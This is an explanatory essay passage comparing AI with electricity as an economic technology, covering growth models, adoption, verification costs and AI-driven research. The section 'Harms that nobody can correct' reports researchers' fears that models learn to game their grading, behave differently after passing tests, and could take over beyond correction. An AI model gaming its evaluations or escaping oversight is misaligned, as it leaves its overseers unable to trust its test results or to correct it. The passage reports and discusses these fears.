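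The economist Diane Coyle accepts the comparison with electricity and uses it to limit expectations. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), she notes that electricity generation is only about 2 percent of British GDP. The rest of the economy could not run without it, but it no longer drives growth. She expects AI's share to shrink in the same way as its products become cheap, while growth comes from problems that people still want solved. Zeytoon-Nejad's *AI and the Economy* (2026) also notes that the value of electricity lay mostly in other industries. A small share of GDP therefore does not mean a small benefit.

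### How cheap AI could raise growth

A formula in Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, shows how Coyle's point works. They treat the economy as a collection of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. With the value they choose for how poorly, the cost of producing a unit of output is

(sum over all tasks of w × √c)²,

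where w is a task's share of spending at the start and c is its cost compared with the start. Suppose AI cuts the cost of 30 percent of tasks to a hundredth and leaves the others alone. The cost of output falls to (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1)² = 0.53, so the same workers can produce about 88 percent more. But the share of spending that goes to the cheap tasks falls from 30 percent to about 4 percent. Even if those tasks became free, output could only about double, because people would still have to do the other 70 percent.

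Economists call the remaining tasks weak links. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI to these weak links, citing a paper by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040.

The speed of adoption matters as much as the final gain. The 88 percent gain in the example would add about 6.5 percentage points to annual growth if it arrived over ten years, but about 1.6 points if it took forty years, as the gains from electric motors did.

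Anthropic's economists used their model to describe three possible American economies in 2030. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) and Coyle.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that involve AI | 4% | 12% | nearly a third |
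| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Yearly growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | almost unchanged | 4.6% | nearly 12% |
| Workers' share of income (now 60%) | 59% | 56% | 45% |

Anthropic compares the modest case to the internet and expects the substantial case to exceed the internet or the railway. The extreme case has no precedent. Coyle likens its growth to China's over the past quarter-century, but China's economy grew by about 10 percent a year at its fastest. Over 25 years, 10 percent annual growth would make an economy about 11 times larger, while the extreme case's 15.4 percent would make it about 36 times larger.

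Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Some economists who reviewed them thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data.

Researchers who expect explosive growth get similar figures. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explain that growth could be so fast because AI workers can be added more quickly than human ones. A country can't quickly double its number of workers, but it can spend some of its extra output on chips, which run more AI workers, which produce more output. The example with the 88 percent gain leaves this out because it keeps the workforce fixed. Electric motors also replaced labour, but each new factory still needed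 people to run it.

Epoch AI and Anthropic therefore get double-digit growth from AI doing roughly a third of the economy's tasks, and much of their disagreement with Moll and Imas is about how soon that could happen. Estimates based on present trends vary widely. A table in Cunningham's *forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) includes one forecast of about 0.15 percentage points of extra growth a year and another of almost 1.5. In *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (2026), Wachter and Wachter infer from the size of AI investment that the economy could gain 5 to 58 points of extra growth in total by 2030.

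### Adoption and improvement

AI has reached people much faster than electricity did. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and counted 800 million weekly users by October 2025. In 1899, 17 years after the Pearl Street station opened, 3 percent of American homes had electric light. Electricity companies had to run a wire to every house, whereas ChatGPT worked on phones and computers that people already owned. One cause of electricity's slow spread, the need to build a network, therefore hardly applies to AI.

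People use AI much more than they did in 2024, but counts of users still overstate how much work it does. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, 88 percent of respondents said their organisations used AI, up from 78 percent a year earlier. Yet Clark Center's *AI and Growth* notes that only about a third of companies had begun to expand their AI programmes beyond experiments and pilots. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an earlier study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

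The comparison fits worst on speed of improvement. Between 1883 and 1920, electric bulbs became about 4 percent more efficient each year. Epoch AI (2025) estimated in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* that the price of matching a given test score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. The money price of light took almost two centuries to fall 300-fold.

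Such rapid improvement can speed up adoption, but it can also make buyers wait for the next version, as telephone companies often did.

### Reorganisation and checking

Frey, an economic historian, thinks that AI creates an obstacle that earlier digital tools mostly did not. A spreadsheet can repeat a user's mistake, but it does not make up results. AI can produce a false answer that looks right, so whoever is responsible for the result has to check it. Frey calls this burden a "verification tax". In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for invented citations that opposing lawyers had found in one of its court filings.

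Suppose a report takes five hours to write and AI drafts it in minutes. If checking the draft takes two hours, the writer saves about three. If the writer has to reconstruct all the reasoning and that takes six hours, using AI adds about an hour. Frey cites a study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent, mostly by helping novices, and a trial in which experienced programmers were about 19 percent slower with AI. The programmers used tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than today's, so the trial is now stronger evidence that checking can take a lot of time than that AI slows programmers down.

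The difficulty of checking also varies by subject. A computer can easily check a mathematical proof, which may be one reason AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. A company's strategy or a patient's diagnosis is harder to check. Frey therefore wants firms and courts to develop audit trails and standards of care, which are complementary innovations like the light single-storey factory.

An AI that could do a whole job as a person does might require much less reorganisation, since firms already know how to take on staff. Erdil and Besiroglu have this kind of AI in mind when they write of systems that broadly substitute for human labour. Moll and Imas reply that adding AI to the economy is different from adding a million new workers. Their disagreement is partly about what future systems will be able to do, which the history of electric motors can't settle.

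### The productivity figures so far

The national statistics show little sign of a surge in productivity. American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Frey prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of running people and machines harder in good times, which showed growth of only 0.2 percent over the year. Christopher Pissarides, a 2010 Nobel laureate in economics, told Bloomberg in mid-2026 that he saw almost no evidence of AI clearly raising productivity, according to TechNews' *諾貝爾獎經濟學家潑冷水* (2026).

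GDP statistics may overstate or understate AI's contribution to the economy. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that GDP counts the huge spending on data centres at once, which can exaggerate AI's immediate contribution. GDP can also miss the wider gains, partly because firms record much of the cost of training models and preparing data as a running expense rather than an investment. The J-curve would produce a similar gap between measured and actual gains.

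ChatGPT is four years old. In 1886, four years after Pearl Street opened, electric motors provided less than half a percent of factory power, and nobody could have found their effect in national statistics. Korinek and colleagues accept that AI's effects on the labour market have been muted so far, and say this is consistent both with effects that stay small and with the very beginning of extreme ones. The muted effects are stronger evidence against predictions of an immediate boom than against predictions of one around 2030, since in all three Anthropic scenarios most of the change comes after 2027.

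### AI that works on its successors

AI differs from electricity in that it can already do some of the research that improves it. Electricity helped to make electrical equipment, as when General Electric ran its Schenectady plant on motors, but engineers designed each new motor, and better motors did not increase the number of engineers.

A simple model shows why this could matter so much. Suppose that each doubling of all the research done so far doubles AI's efficiency r times. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. With a fixed number of human researchers, it also takes 2^(1/r) times as long. If AI does the research, and doubling its efficiency doubles the research done per day, each doubling takes only half that multiple, or 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last. The table shows how long each doubling takes compared with the one before it.

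| r | Fixed number of human researchers | AI does the research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as long | 2 times as long |
| 1 | 2 times as long | the same |
| 2 | 1.4 times as long | 0.7 times as long |

If r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, all the later doublings would fit into the next two and a half years. In practice something would stop the process, such as a shortage of chips for experiments. Korinek and colleagues assume that physical tasks hold research back, so in their model faster research adds less than 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. They call this "likely a lower bound" because they leave out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other. Anthropic also thinks the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. However, the model takes AI's abilities as given, so self-improvement is an assumption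 rather than a result.

The best evidence comes from the AI companies. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates the share of research tasks assigned by OpenAI staff that the company's agents completed unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

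If AI did 46 percent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.85 times as fast. The true gain is probably smaller, because staff choose which tasks to hand over, failed attempts waste time, and much research takes longer than four hours. But the share doubled in seven months.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This resembles the factories that attached an electric motor to their old shafts, where the motor did much of the work but the rest of the process limited the speed of production.

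A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have meant something looser than what the October report measured, or the situation may have changed. The report is stronger evidence about the period it covers, because it tracked an index of the models' abilities, which had risen at a steady rate.

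### Harms that nobody can correct

The history of electrical safety fits some of AI's harms quite well. Altman compared AI with electricity again in September 2026, and Ridyard (2026) replied in a newspaper column, *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?*, that electricity comes with many regulations and safety protocols. AI's users and regulators could learn to deal with harms such as invented legal citations as fire insurers did, by seeing what goes wrong and revising the rules.

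Some researchers fear a different harm, an AI takeover. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, said in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of one within three years. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

If he is right, AI differs from electricity in two ways. Exposed wires killed people one at a time, in public, and New York could take the wires down. An AI takeover might leave nobody able to correct the mistake, and the models of delay give very different results for permanent and temporary losses. AI is also harder to test. A switch that passed an insurer's test worked the same way in a customer's house, but a model that has learned to game its grading may pass a test and behave differently afterwards.

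Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with this forecast. They expect people to keep control with fairly ordinary methods, such as monitoring AI systems and restricting their permissions, and they think slow adoption leaves time to improve these methods. Their argument is weakest for the AI companies themselves, which can use a new model in their own research months before the public sees it.

The historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects to such comparisons altogether. In *Against historic normalization*, he argues that people reach for historical analogies when they are uncertain and usually choose ones with a reassuring end. His example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but the point applies even better to electricity, which is widely known to have turned out well. He adds that stopping the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash, whereas he expects AI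 to be very hard to stop because of investors' stakes in it.

### What people are really disagreeing about

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025) of Georgetown University examine why experts differ so widely about AI's effects. They call those who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it likely. Weak skeptics make their own long-range forecasts and predict slower progress, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully make such forecasts. Fisher and Severini trace the dispute to three questions that they think science can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how long a period of history forecasters should use, and whether technical progress will speed up, hold steady or slow down.

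Only the question about biology concerns the technology itself, and it matters less for the economy than for philosophy. A firm that wants a contract reviewed does not need to know whether the reviewer is truly intelligent. People can test whether AI can do a given task, and several doubts that Fisher and Severini reported in January 2025 have since become easier to judge. They cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI would not outperform people by learning from human examples where nobody has good information about the right outcome. AI's results in mathematics do not refute him, because a proof is either right or wrong, but they show that AI can do more than many skeptics supposed.

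People disagree about which period of history is the best guide to growth with AI. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, Tamay Besiroglu argues that faster growth has plenty of precedent, since farming societies probably grew faster than hunter-gatherers and industrial societies grew faster still. The opposing view starts from the past 150 years, when income per person in the United States grew by about 2 percent a year through electrification, cars and computers. Both approaches would have failed at times, since someone in 1750 who looked only at recent centuries would have missed the Industrial Revolution, and someone in 1900 who expected growth to keep speeding up would have been wrong for more than a century. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Moll and Imas, mostly reason from the recent period.

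The direction of progress is also partly a historical question, and forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated it. Henry Adams, an American historian, thought in 1909 that technical progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis, a leading critic of such predictions, expected internet use to level off at about 72 percent, but it is now around 92 percent in the United States.

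Fisher and Severini describe three cases, in which obstacles to innovation grow faster than innovations, at the same rate or more slowly. These correspond to r below, equal to and above 1 in the table on AI research. Economy-wide evidence points to the first case. By one estimate they cite, the yield from each unit of research effort halves every 13 years. That estimate comes from a period when people did the research. Whether it still holds when AI does much of the work depends on the technology, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's figures are early attempts to measure this.

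Fisher and Severini also warn that believing AI is inevitable can help bring it about. Companies and governments that expect whoever develops it first to gain a decisive advantage have a strong reason to race, and the race makes the forecast more likely to come true.
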